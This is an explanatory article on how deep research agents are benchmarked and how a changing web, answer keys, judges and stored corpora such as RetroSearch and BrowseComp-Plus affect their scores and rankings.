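# Evaluating deep research agents on a changing web

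## What is a deep research agent, and what does evaluating one involve?

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes an open question, searches the web over many steps, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Google added one, called Deep Research, to its Gemini assistant in December 2024, and OpenAI added a feature of the same name to ChatGPT two months later. People use these agents for market comparisons, literature surveys, policy papers and other work that would take a person hours. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports that a run takes 5 to 30 minutes.

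Researchers evaluate a deep research agent with a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a method of scoring the results. This is difficult because the web changes from day to day, so the agent may find different pages when it is run twice on the same question, and because a research question worth asking rarely has only one correct report.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a user asks which countries now ban smartphones in schools and whether the bans have helped pupils. An answer that is correct in March may be wrong by September if a parliament passes a new law in between.

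A language model does the reading and the deciding. Around it sits the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, a budget of steps and a workflow. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the tools to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, stop. With those three, a run goes roughly like this:

1. The agent splits the question into parts: find the countries with a national ban, check the date of each law, look for studies of the effects. In Google's version the user can revise this plan or approve it before the search begins, as Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, describes.
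2. It sends a query to a search engine, say "national school smartphone ban list".
3. The search engine returns a ranked list of results. Each has a title, an address and a snippet of text.
4. The agent picks a result and fetches the text of that page.
5. The text joins the agent's running history of queries and pages, along with any notes that the harness lets it keep.
6. The agent writes its next query in the light of what it has read. If the page mentions a law due to take effect next term, it may search for that law by name.
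7. After some number of rounds it stops, either because it has enough material or because the budget has run out.
8. It writes the report and links its statements to the pages behind them.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat, often dozens of times. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), groups the whole process into four stages: planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation.

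It is hard for an agent to know when to stop searching. No web page certifies that a list of school bans is complete, so the agent has to judge when further searching would turn up little. Its budget seldom forces it to stop. In *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) allowed their agents 50 actions per task and found that the agents rarely went over.

A deep research agent can fail at every step, for different reasons. A page may no longer exist, or a site may block automated readers. Yu and colleagues classify these as system-level errors, separate from failures of judgement such as relying on snippets without opening the page, or stopping too early. When writing the report, the agent may ignore a conflict between two sources or fill a gap in the evidence from the model's memory. An evaluation based only on the final text cannot easily distinguish an agent that was blocked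 from a page from one that didn't search thoroughly.

Researchers don't fully agree on what makes a task "deep research". Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, argue that it is a task that requires a lot of searching and some real reasoning, whether or not it ends in a long report. Their rough thresholds are 20 pieces of information, 10 queries and ten minutes of an expert's time. By this definition, whether a question qualifies depends partly on what is already online. If someone published an up-to-date table of school phone bans tomorrow, the first half of the example question would become a lookup.

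### Short answers and open reports

Some search tasks have one checkable answer. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a test for general AI assistants, consists of 466 such tasks. One asks for the enrolment count that the US National Institutes of Health lists for a particular clinical trial on acne patients, and the answer is 90. A script compares the agent's answer with the key, allowing for little more than differences in format.

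That simplicity took work. Two further annotators answered each question independently, and only 68% of the questions passed without changes. Mialon and colleagues also added dates to many questions, or specified a version of a page, because an edit to a Wikipedia article could remove the evidence. They acknowledged that the resulting questions can read unnaturally. A real user, they wrote, would ask an under-specified question, and a useful assistant would respond by citing its sources or keeping the most trustworthy one. They left grading such answers to future work.

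The question about school phones is under-specified in this way. It leaves open whether a rule against phones in lessons counts as a ban if pupils may use them at lunch, and whether "helped" refers to exam results or to bullying. One good report might go country by country, while another might start from the three best studies and cover little of the rest of the world. If a marker compared both with a single model answer, one of them would lose points despite being good. For this reason, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls a definitive standard answer for complex research questions "almost impossible" to establish.

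Checking the facts alone doesn't solve the problem either, because a report of two true sentences would pass. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that factuality checks in general catch unsupported statements but miss whatever the report left out.

Report benchmarks give separate marks for whether the important facts appear, whether the cited pages support the text, and whether the report is well organised and answers the request. An agent can beat another on one of these and lose to it on the next. When Du and colleagues tested the agents of early 2025, Google's had the highest score for report quality (48.9, against 42.3 for Perplexity's), but Perplexity's citations supported its text more often (90% of the time, against 81% for Google's). Which of the two did better depends on what the reader wanted the report for.

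### The vocabulary of marking

A claim is a single checkable statement in a report. A rubric is a list of separate criteria, often weighted, for marking a report. One criterion could be "gives the year in which each ban took effect". Huang and colleagues call each criterion a "rubric", so their 144 cases have 44,102 rubrics, about 300 per case. Few teams could mark at that scale by hand, so most use an LLM judge, which is a language model that marks another system's output.

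Precision, recall and F1 measure how well one list matches another. For the first half of the example question, the ground truth (the facts that the benchmark's makers treat as correct) lists 10 countries with a ban. The agent's report names 8 countries, 6 of which are in the ground truth.

- Precision is the share of the agent's answers that are correct: 6/8 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the correct answers that the agent found: 6/10 = 0.60.
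- F1 combines the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

F1 is useful because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A report that just named 200 countries and territories would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.53, but F1 would be about 0.10.

Now suppose the makers drew up their list in March, the agent ran in September, and its two "wrong" countries had passed laws over the summer. Scored against a corrected list of 12 countries, the same report has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80.

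Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two markers, such as an LLM judge and a person, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each marker passes 70 of the same 100 claims, and they agree on 80. Two markers who each passed 70% of claims at random would agree on about 58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or roughly 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

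### What can move a score

A deep research agent's score depends on at least six things: the task, the model, the harness, the state of the web when the agent runs, the state of the web when someone grades the report, and the judge. Image recognition was much easier to evaluate. Dammu (2026) notes in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* that the ImageNet challenge gave every team the same task and the same fixed set of pictures, so a better score meant a better method.

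An agent's score depends heavily on the subject. Across the 16 agents that Huang and colleagues tested, average coverage of the expected knowledge was 54% on software development and 29% on industrial topics. The same agents would have had different totals on a benchmark with a different mix of subjects.

The model also affects the score. Huang and colleagues ran seven models in one harness with the same budget and the same stored copy of Wikipedia, and the scores ranged from 32% to 48%. It is harder to know which model a commercial product is using. Du and colleagues used reports from Google's agent as their reference, and could not confirm whether Google had changed the model while they were collecting the reports.

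The harness includes the search tool, which can affect how many questions an agent answers correctly. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing only the search method while keeping the questions and the model fixed. It used a frozen corpus, a stored set of about 100,000 pages that was the same for every agent and every run. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, an older method that matches keywords, and 70.1% with a neural method that matches by meaning.

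Other comparisons of harnesses are less clear. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports nearly the same GAIA score for GPT-4.1 in two harnesses, 50.3% and 49.7%. The same table has Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 64.2% and 37.0%, but the higher score comes from a run with the model's reasoning set to "high" and the lower from a run without that setting, so the harness may not explain the gap. In Huang and colleagues' results, Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in their harness. But their harness also searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and they had built the marking criteria from Wikipedia, so the gain may be due as much to the source as to the software.

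The live web, meaning the web as it stands when an agent or a judge fetches a page, affects both the run and the marking. During the run, it determines which pages the agent can find and whether the answer in the key is still correct. During marking, it can change the verdict on a citation. Du and colleagues' method, for example, fetches each cited page afresh and has a judge decide whether the text supports the claim. A citation that was sound when the agent made it may fail if the page's owner has since rewritten it.

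Long or complicated citation styles can distort a judge's scores, even though they have nothing to do with the research. Du and colleagues therefore strip the citation formatting from every report before judging its quality. A team that skipped this step could get different scores for the same reports.

Any of the six can change between one published score and the next. A higher score six months later may come from a better model or a new web page that answers the question directly.

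### How the field got here

Short-answer tests came first. When GAIA appeared in November 2023, people answered 92% of its questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its new deep research agent scored 67% on a single attempt. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released later that year, was a harder test of the same kind, with 1,266 questions about facts that are difficult to find but easy to check. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) describes headline scores on browsing tests of this sort as reportedly "largely saturated", so both tests are now of little use for comparing the best systems.

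Perplexity and xAI soon followed Google and OpenAI in launching agents. These products changed what there was to test, because they all produced long, cited reports that couldn't be marked against an answer key. Benchmarks for reports appeared in mid-2025, and Du and colleagues published one of the first. To make it resemble real use, they sorted 96,147 queries from users of a search chatbot by subject, then had specialists write 100 tasks in the same proportions. That August, Java and colleagues released LiveDRBench, whose tasks they can renew as the web changes.

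The naming has not kept up. Four separate benchmarks have names that are easy to confuse, among them *DRBench* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow:

| Name | Makers | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research Bench | Bosse and colleagues, at the company FutureSearch | 89 web research tasks on a frozen corpus |
| DeepResearch Bench | Du and colleagues | 100 report-writing tasks; it has a successor, DeepResearch Bench II |
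| DRBench | ServiceNow | 100 tasks that combine private company files with the public web |
| DRBench Pro | Huang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Tencent | breadth and depth of coverage in 144 cases |

The first two names differ only by a space, and DRBench Pro is unrelated to DRBench. The abbreviation "DRB" is also ambiguous, because FutureSearch uses it in the address of its leaderboard, while Huang and colleagues use it for the benchmark by Du and colleagues.

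## How much do scores change when the web changes?

Changes on the web can make a task easier or harder. They can also cause a marker to fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. Five kinds of change matter most, shown here with the question about school phone bans:

| What changes | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | A parliament passes a ban after the makers wrote the answer key | Wrongly marked: an up-to-date answer fails and an outdated one passes |
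| A cited page | A ministry rewrites or deletes the page that the report cites | Wrongly marked, if the aim is to judge the citation as it stood when the agent made it |
| The search ranking | News stories push the best study off the first page of results | Easier or harder, depending on what moved up |
| The number of pages that state the answer | A charity publishes a full list of national bans | Easier: part of the research becomes a lookup |
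| Access to a site | The ministry's site starts blocking automated readers | Harder, or impossible |

True answers change faster in some subjects than in others, and finance is among the faster ones. In *LiveSearch*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of 109 finance questions fixed and recomputed the answers from a professional data service on three consecutive days. The answers to 76 questions (70%) changed at least once, including all 18 about US shares, while interest rates barely moved. An agent that repeated the previous day's correct answers would have failed 66 questions on the second day and 68 on the third, even with some allowance for rounding.

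General knowledge goes out of date more slowly. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took five popular question sets from 2017 to 2023, picked out the questions whose answers can change, and looked up the current answers in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to those questions were out of date. One answer key still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. The 64% figure, from a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, is probably too high, because random guesses would disagree with the key only half the time and the lookup method was right in about 90% of the cases that people checked.

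An outdated answer key lowers some models' scores more than others. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave current answers that were marked wrong on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the set, compared with 9% to 15% for the older Llama-2-7B. An outdated key can therefore shrink the lead of a more up-to-date system. Agents that search the web probably lose more marks than either of these models, because they are designed to find current answers.

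Counting dead links can overstate how much the web has changed, because some of those links never worked. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked more than 200,000 links cited by language models and research agents. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% did not open, while 3% to 13% had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed. Pages that exist can also fail to load. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) lists timeouts and rate limits among the causes of failed fetches during citation checks.

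Blocked sites and outdated tasks have led researchers to run different versions of the same test. WebVoyager, a benchmark for agents that operate live websites, has 643 tasks. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports scores on 536 of them, leaving out tasks that were outdated or that no agent could complete from the network used for testing. *RMSWeb* (2026) drops 55 tasks as outdated beyond repair and uses the other 588, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. In *WebFovea* (2026), 16 of 100 live tasks were on sites that the team's network could not reach, and about 13 others had a reference answer that was outdated or used a different definition. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that 47% of the tasks in an older set were invalid or outdated.

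A site's owner can also redesign it without changing its content. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) built three websites in six designs each, from early-internet to modern, with the same content and tasks. When the model Qwen-3 VL 8B worked from screenshots with labelled elements, its success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across the designs. When it read the page's code, the range was only 20.4% to 27.8%. Deep research agents mostly read text, so a redesign should affect them less than it affects agents that work from screenshots.

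### Scores also move when the web stands still

A language model rarely researches a question the same way twice. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes an unchanged agent that scored 116 and 109 on consecutive runs. From one run to the next, the verdicts on 15 to 28 criteria changed.

A model's total score can stay the same even when its individual answers change. Wang and colleagues compared a DeepSeek model's answers to the same 85 questions two days apart. It got 57 right on each date, but 11 answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. For six of the 11 answers that became wrong, the correct answer was the same on both dates, so an updated answer key doesn't explain them.

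To measure the effect of the web, then, it helps to hold the agent's work fixed and let only the web change.

### Marking the same work a month later

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the DRBench Pro team) has 77 tasks of the kind people might give an assistant: comparing products, planning a trip, researching a market, building a spreadsheet. Many of the right answers depend on current prices or availability, so the benchmark fixes the conditions that a good result must meet, an average of 7.6 per task, but not the result itself.

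One task asks the agent to recommend one to three studio flats for rent. Any flats are acceptable if the agent correctly calculates the monthly and move-in costs, both costs are under the user's limits, and the property's own listing page supports the rent and the availability date. The conditions can also include things the user would need but did not mention, such as cold-weather advice for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota.

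The marking combines three methods:

- Code checks whatever it can settle from the submission alone, such as arithmetic and file structure.
- A language model compares factual claims with the live version of the page that the agent cited. If the page will not load, the claim counts as unverified and not as false.
- An LLM judge scores each part of the result from 1 to 5 against written descriptions, with the findings of the other two checks in front of it.

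A task's score is a weighted average of the scores for its parts. The agent passes a task if it scores at least 85% overall and no part scores below 3. An agent can fail a citation check and still pass the task, because one missing page may matter little to the overall result.

The team tested 23 combinations of model and harness. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both in the Claude Code harness, tied for the highest pass rate at 54.55%, or 42 of the 77 tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra followed at 49.35%. Across all 1,771 runs, 32.30% passed. Pass rates depend heavily on the pass mark, but the order of the agents changes much less. For the 19 configurations on the main leaderboard, lowering the mark to 75% raises the overall pass rate from 31.72% to 53.86%, and raising the mark to 95% cuts the rate to 7.38%.

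The harness made a large difference here too. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.47% of tasks in one harness and 12.99% in another. Among the strongest agents, the most common research fault was claiming more than the cited page supported. Weaker agents more often contradicted the page they cited. When asked for the next meetings of several machine-learning conferences, one weaker agent placed the 2027 CVPR conference in Nashville, where an earlier meeting was held, but cited a page that listed Seattle.

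To measure drift, Huang, Wang and colleagues marked the same finished work on all 77 tasks three times. The mean score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. The agent's output was identical each time, so the 7.6-point drop came from the marking, and the researchers attribute it to changes in the cited pages.

The drop seems too large to be just noise in the judge. When the team marked another fixed set of work five times against the same evidence, the scores stayed between 85.52% and 86.26%. Pages that temporarily failed to load could account for some of the drop, though, since an unverified claim can also lower a score. The reported totals do not separate these failed pages from edited pages.

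A loss of 7.6 points is big enough to matter in a comparison. Cutting an agent's time limit from 50 minutes to 15 lowered its score by less, 5.5 points, on a sample of 25 of the tasks.

The team also ran three agents from scratch twice, 30 days apart, and scored each round promptly. These scores showed no systematic decline, and the agents ranked in the same order both times. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings (87.4%) stayed the same.

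Together, the two experiments suggest that the tasks had not become noticeably harder over the month. An agent searching in the second round could find the new price or the new listing, but the old work lost marks because its evidence was out of date. To measure how well an agent did its research, a team should therefore mark the work soon after the run, or save the cited pages at the time of the run. It should also use the same delay for every agent. If it marked one agent's work on the day of the run and an equally good agent's work a month later, the second agent could score several points lower.

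Late marking is still useful for estimating how much of a report will hold up over time. The falling score is a rough measure of this, which may help someone who plans to rely on the report for a month.

The evidence on rankings is weaker. Three agents can finish in only six orders, so the same order would repeat one time in six by chance. A repeat also provides little evidence about agents that are nearly tied.

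### The same search, three months apart

Retrieval drift is change over time in what a search engine returns for the same query. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) measured it in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, which tests an LLM judge that searches the web when it is unsure of a verdict. For 2,000 questions from each of two older question sets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, they repeated the original searches about three months later and compared the top three web addresses from the two dates.

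They measured Jaccard overlap, which is the number of pages in both lists divided by the number of distinct pages across the two. Two lists of three pages have an overlap of 2/4 = 0.5 if they share two pages and 1/5 = 0.2 if they share one.

| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap, taking rank into account | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Mean overlap, ignoring rank | 0.47 | 0.40 |

After three months, a typical list had kept one or two of its three pages, often in a different order. Some of this turnover may be unrelated to the passage of time, because a search engine can return different results for the same query within a day. Repeating the searches on the same day would show how large this effect is.

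The new pages made little difference to the judge. Badshah and colleagues let it abstain when unsure and set a ceiling on its error rate. With a ceiling of 20%, its actual error rate went from 16% to 15% on TriviaQA and stayed at 18% on HotpotQA. The share of questions on which it gave a verdict stayed at 100% on TriviaQA and fell from 74% to 72% on HotpotQA. They conclude that drift changed which pages the search returned more than it changed the quality of the evidence.

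That is reassuring for trivia, where many pages repeat the same settled fact and one can stand in for another. It's less clear that the finding applies to research reports. The answer to whether phone bans helped pupils may depend on two or three studies, and a report that misses them will be worse. A different search result early in a run can also change what the agent searches for later.

### Repeating recorded tool calls

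Agents increasingly get information through tools as well as web pages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside services such as databases, and a program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' calls to these servers, then repeated the calls later and compared the results.

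Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned the same result as before. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different. Only 0.4% had clearly broken, because the tool's interface had changed or the data had gone. The spread between domains was wide:

| Domain | Completed calls | Identical result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tooling | 29 | 90% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% |
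| AI and agent tooling | 115 | 36% |
| Industry and business | 41 | 29% |
| Reference and knowledge | 48 | 27% |
| Geography and weather | 30 | 27% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% |
| Other domains | 61 | 43% |

The overall figure depends heavily on law, which accounted for 46% of the calls. Without law, about 38% of the results would have been identical. Many of the law calls went to one publisher's servers for different countries, some of which always returned identical results and others almost never did. The 26% figure may therefore not reflect how stable law is as a subject.

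Another 320 calls failed for reasons the researchers could not establish, and they left these out of the percentages. If all of these failures were permanent, the share of broken calls would be 26% instead of 0.4%. The researchers retried each call only once, so they could not tell a dead service from a temporary fault.

Search results can change without changing the answer. When a database of court cases gains a new entry, a search of it returns something new even if the agent needed only an old case. The subject alone is a poor guide to how fast answers change. More than half of the finance results here came back identical, whereas most of the finance answers in *LiveSearch* changed within three days. *LiveSearch* used questions about the latest figures, which are the most likely to change.

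Differences between domains would still distort a live comparison. An agent tested on developer tools would get nearly the same data as last time, while one tested on health sources would get mostly new data. Kamiński and colleagues therefore score agents on recorded results, much like using a frozen corpus.

### When the documents move

The ranking of systems does not always change when the sources do. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) studied 203 questions from programmers about LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models. It used snapshots of the documents in ten related code repositories, taken from October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, LangChain's own repository shrank by 67%, from 11,037 document chunks to 3,628, as its maintainers reorganised it and removed old material.

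The researchers had broken the answers into 640 key facts. They used a language model to check whether each fact still had at least one supporting document, and all but one did. Much of the information now appeared elsewhere. LangChain's repository held 51% of the supporting documents in 2024 and 25% in 2025, while the share in LlamaIndex, a competing library, rose from 16% to 23%. For one question about loading PDF files, the number of supporting documents rose from 12 to 26, now spread over six repositories, which may have made the answer easier to find.

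Kuissi and colleagues then ranked 14 retrieval systems on each collection. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which takes the share of pairs in the same order and subtracts the share in the opposite order. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, so the values translate into numbers of swapped pairs:

| What the measure rewards | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swapped, of 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the supporting documents (top 50 results) | 0.978 | 1 |
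| Ranking relevant and varied documents highly (top 10) | 0.846 | 7 |
| Covering all the key facts (top 20) | 0.692 | 14 |

The rankings changed little on the first measure but more on coverage, where the top two systems swapped places. Coverage is the closest of the three measures to what a research report requires, since writing one means bringing together many facts, not just finding one relevant page.

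The stability also depended on the researchers working out again, in 2025, which documents supported each fact. If they had kept the 2024 list, a system that found the right passage in its new location would have received no credit. The key facts still came from the old answers, so a document can support a fact about how a library worked in 2024 even if a programmer in 2025 should do something else.

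### Long reports over a year

None of these figures directly estimates how much the score of a long, cited report changes over a year. *EverydayBench* has the closest method, but its longest delay is 30 days and many of its tasks involve prices or bookings. *Still Fresh?* covers a full year, but it tests search systems on documents from one area of software. The URL overlaps and repeated tool calls measure changes in an agent's inputs, and even large changes in those inputs may barely affect the score.

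The monthly figure also can't simply be extended to a year. The EverydayBench score fell by about 0.30 points a day over the first 20 days and 0.16 a day over the next ten. Even at the slower rate, it would drop from 61% to about 8% by the end of a year, which is hard to believe for any report that contains settled facts. The claims most likely to change probably fail early, and the rest may last for years. How the loss levels off for a policy paper or a literature survey is an open question. Answering it would require grading the same reports repeatedly over a year, keeping copies of the cited pages from the day of the run, and rerunning the agents at each grading date for comparison.

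## Can agents be tested fairly on a stored copy of the web?

Testing agents on a stored copy of the web keeps changes to live pages from favoring one agent over another, but it is less realistic. Researchers who ran the same systems on stored and live pages found that the systems ranked in mostly the same order, at least when the gaps between them were large. The scores differed, in one pair of tests by a factor of about two. Outsiders cannot test most commercial agents this way because the products come with their own search.

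### How RetroSearch works

One of the most direct comparisons comes from FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench. Its 89 tasks resemble an analyst's work, and about 40% grew out of the company's client projects. To make the tasks repeatable, Bosse and colleagues built RetroSearch, which imitates Google search but returns only pages that have a saved copy.

The team saves most of these pages when it writes a task:

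1. A program searches for background on the subject.
2. It uses the results to generate more specific searches, which lead to further searches in turn. For a task about the most notable cybersecurity incidents from 2015 to 2024, these might cover ransomware attacks or annual security reports.
3. A scraping service downloads the pages that come up, and the team stores their text.

The program follows a fixed routine and is not an agent, because Bosse and colleagues did not want to fill the store with the pages an agent like those being tested would look for.

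During the test, an agent's query goes through five steps:

1. RetroSearch sends the query to a live Google search service.
2. It looks for a saved copy of each result, first in its own store and then in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.
3. It drops every result without a saved copy.
4. A language model writes a new snippet for each remaining page, using roughly the first 5,000 characters of the text.
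5. The agent receives the list in Google's usual format. If it opens a page, it gets the saved version.

Common Crawl is less useful for current events because most news sites block its crawler. The agent may also read pages that the team saved for other tasks, as long as they date from the same period.

The stores are large compared with what an agent reads in a run of a few dozen steps:

| Task type | Example | Tasks | Median pages stored per task |
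|---|---|---|---|
| Find a number | Total US recalls of medical devices in Class II | 18 | 15,284 |
| Find a dataset | Stock-market launches at $5 or more a share, by year since 1980 | 12 | 20,627 |
| Find the original source | Where a statistic about clicks on phishing links came from | 11 | 38,518 |
| Validate a claim | Whether a ChatGPT query uses at least ten times the energy of a Google search | 12 | 9,993 |
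| Derive a number | How many accounts of chess masters chess.com closed in 2024 | 10 | 17,042 |
| Gather evidence | How difficult the problems in a mathematics benchmark are | 9 | 110,946 |
| List all cases | Working satellites hit by accidental high-speed collisions | 10 | 15,940 |
| Compile a dataset | US software developer jobs by year, 2019 to 2023 | 7 | 15,233 |

None of these tasks requires a long report, so the benchmark tests the research behind a report more than the writing. It marks numbers and original sources as right or wrong, and scores lists and datasets by recall or F1. When the task is to find a number, the agent must also quote a source at least as reliable as the one in the ground truth.

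For claims, the agent gives a probability, and the score depends on how far it is from the one that human analysts chose:

score = 1 − |agent − human| / max(human, 1 − human)

If the analysts put a claim at 90% and the agent puts it at 60%, the score is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. An agent with better judgement than the analysts would lose marks for disagreeing with them. Partly for that reason, Bosse and colleagues estimate that a perfect agent would score only about 0.8 on the whole benchmark.

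### The same models, live and stored

In spring 2025, Bosse and colleagues ran 11 models in one harness, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. They did two runs per task on the live web and two on the stored pages. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still a useful test of the method.

| Model | Live | Stored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
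| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
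| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |
| Mean | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.03 |

The models rank in much the same order in both columns. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.925. Of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 models, 49 kept their order, five swapped and one became a tie. All pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.07 on the live web kept their order on the stored pages.

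The correlation is high partly because the models differ widely in ability. Almost any sensible test would put o3 above GPT-4 Turbo. Among the top seven models, the correlation is only 0.74. Gemini 2.5 Pro was fourth on the live web and tied for first on the stored pages, so someone choosing between the leading models could have picked a different winner depending on which results they used.

Some of the swaps are probably noise. With 89 tasks and two runs each, a second round on the live web would also have produced a slightly different order. Bosse and colleagues didn't report how different it would be, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the change came from the store and how much from ordinary variation between runs.

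Scores from the stored pages and the live web are not interchangeable. Nine of the 11 models did worse on the stored pages. If the store made no difference, nine or more would fall on the same side by chance about 7% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence for a difference because all the models used the same store, so one missing page could have lowered several scores at once. The search snippets may also have lowered scores. Google usually picks a snippet to match the query, while RetroSearch takes its snippets from the top of the page and may leave out the relevant passage.

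The team collected all these results within two months, while the stored pages were still close to the live ones. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a fresh snapshot imitates the web than of how well a two-year-old one would.

### What a stored copy leaves out

If the page with the answer is missing from the stored copy, an agent can fail however well it searches. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenResearcher* that such a failure may reflect either a poor search strategy or a gap in the corpus. When they built a stored corpus for training agents, they first searched the web for each question together with its answer. They saved about 10,000 supporting pages for 6,000 questions and mixed these pages with 15 million other documents.

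That guarantees some route to the answer, but perhaps not the one an agent would take. An agent researching school phone bans might look for each parliament's records when the makers saved newspaper articles instead. Bosse and colleagues crawl widely to limit this problem. They also expect more capable agents to take more predictable routes to the right answer, but acknowledge that a stored copy could hide a new and better approach. This is a weakness in a benchmark for future agents, which ought to reward unusual strategies.

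Missing pages can also make a task easier. Pages that lead to the right answer are fairly simple to predict, but it is much harder to predict all the pages that might mislead an agent, such as a market report with an outdated figure. Without those pages, an agent that trusts sources too readily may appear careful. The lower scores on the stored copy in 2025 suggest that missing pages didn't make the benchmark easier overall, though they could have helped on individual tasks. Agents using a stored copy also avoid the blocked sites and failed downloads of the live web.

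New models cause a different problem, because their training data may include events from after the snapshot. FutureSearch faced this problem in another of its benchmarks, Bench to the Future 3, where agents use saved pages to forecast events that have since taken place. The questions are set in late April or May 2026, and the training data of one model, Claude Opus 5, runs to May 2026. FutureSearch asked the model five questions about events that May, including who won the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. Its lead over other models was also no larger on questions that resolved close to the end of its training. FutureSearch found no sign that the model knew the outcomes, but could not rule out that fresher knowledge of the news helped it search.

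Bosse and colleagues' solution for Deep Research Bench is to take new snapshots periodically and rerun the whole benchmark. This makes comparisons between current models fairer, but the new scores can't be compared with those from the old snapshot. A team that can't afford to rerun the older models loses the long-term record that the frozen corpus was supposed to provide.

Bosse and colleagues could not connect commercial products to RetroSearch, so people ran 11 of them by hand on the live web, once per task. They left out 23 of the 89 tasks, which ask the agent to rebuild an analysis that is already online. The agent must not see that analysis, and testers can't block it from ChatGPT's own search as they can in RetroSearch. On the remaining 66 tasks, ChatGPT with o3 did better than the team's own o3 agent. The difference could come from OpenAI's search tool, its instructions to the model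 or chance.

FutureSearch has since expanded the benchmark to 169 tasks and still runs it on RetroSearch, but its June 2026 leaderboard lists only models, not products. These scores are therefore more useful to a developer choosing a model to build on than to someone choosing a subscription. Epoch AI's *DeepResearchBench* page uses data from this leaderboard, so it doesn't independently confirm the scores.

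RetroSearch also depends on the live web, because Google still determines which saved pages come up and in what order. If a recent event has made an old page more important, the page may rise in the results and give the agent a hint. Bosse and colleagues assumed that this effect was minimal and planned to study it. Tasks could also get harder over the years, even if the saved pages stay the same. As newer pages take over Google's top results, RetroSearch has to drop more of them, and the agent may see fewer results.

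### Fixing the search engine as well

BrowseComp-Plus avoids that problem because its search tool ranks only the stored pages. Chen and colleagues started from the 1,266 questions in OpenAI's BrowseComp, which came with answers but no sources. They gave each question and its answer to o3, which searched the web for pages to support every clue. o3 failed on 124 questions, and the team dropped another 137 because at least one page would not download.

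Fourteen students then checked the remaining 1,005 questions, marking the passage that supported each clue. If evidence was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. After more than 400 hours of work, 830 questions had complete evidence.

The team also added pages to the corpus to make the search difficult. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team saved the pages Google returned for them. Many of these "hard negatives" match part of a question without helping to answer it. The final corpus has 100,195 documents, with an average of about six pages of evidence and 76 hard negatives per question.

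Because the makers know which pages contain the evidence, they can test a model's searching and reasoning separately. Chen and colleagues ran models with a keyword search (BM25) and with a neural search. They then skipped the search and simply gave the model all the evidence:

| Model | Keyword search | Neural search | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

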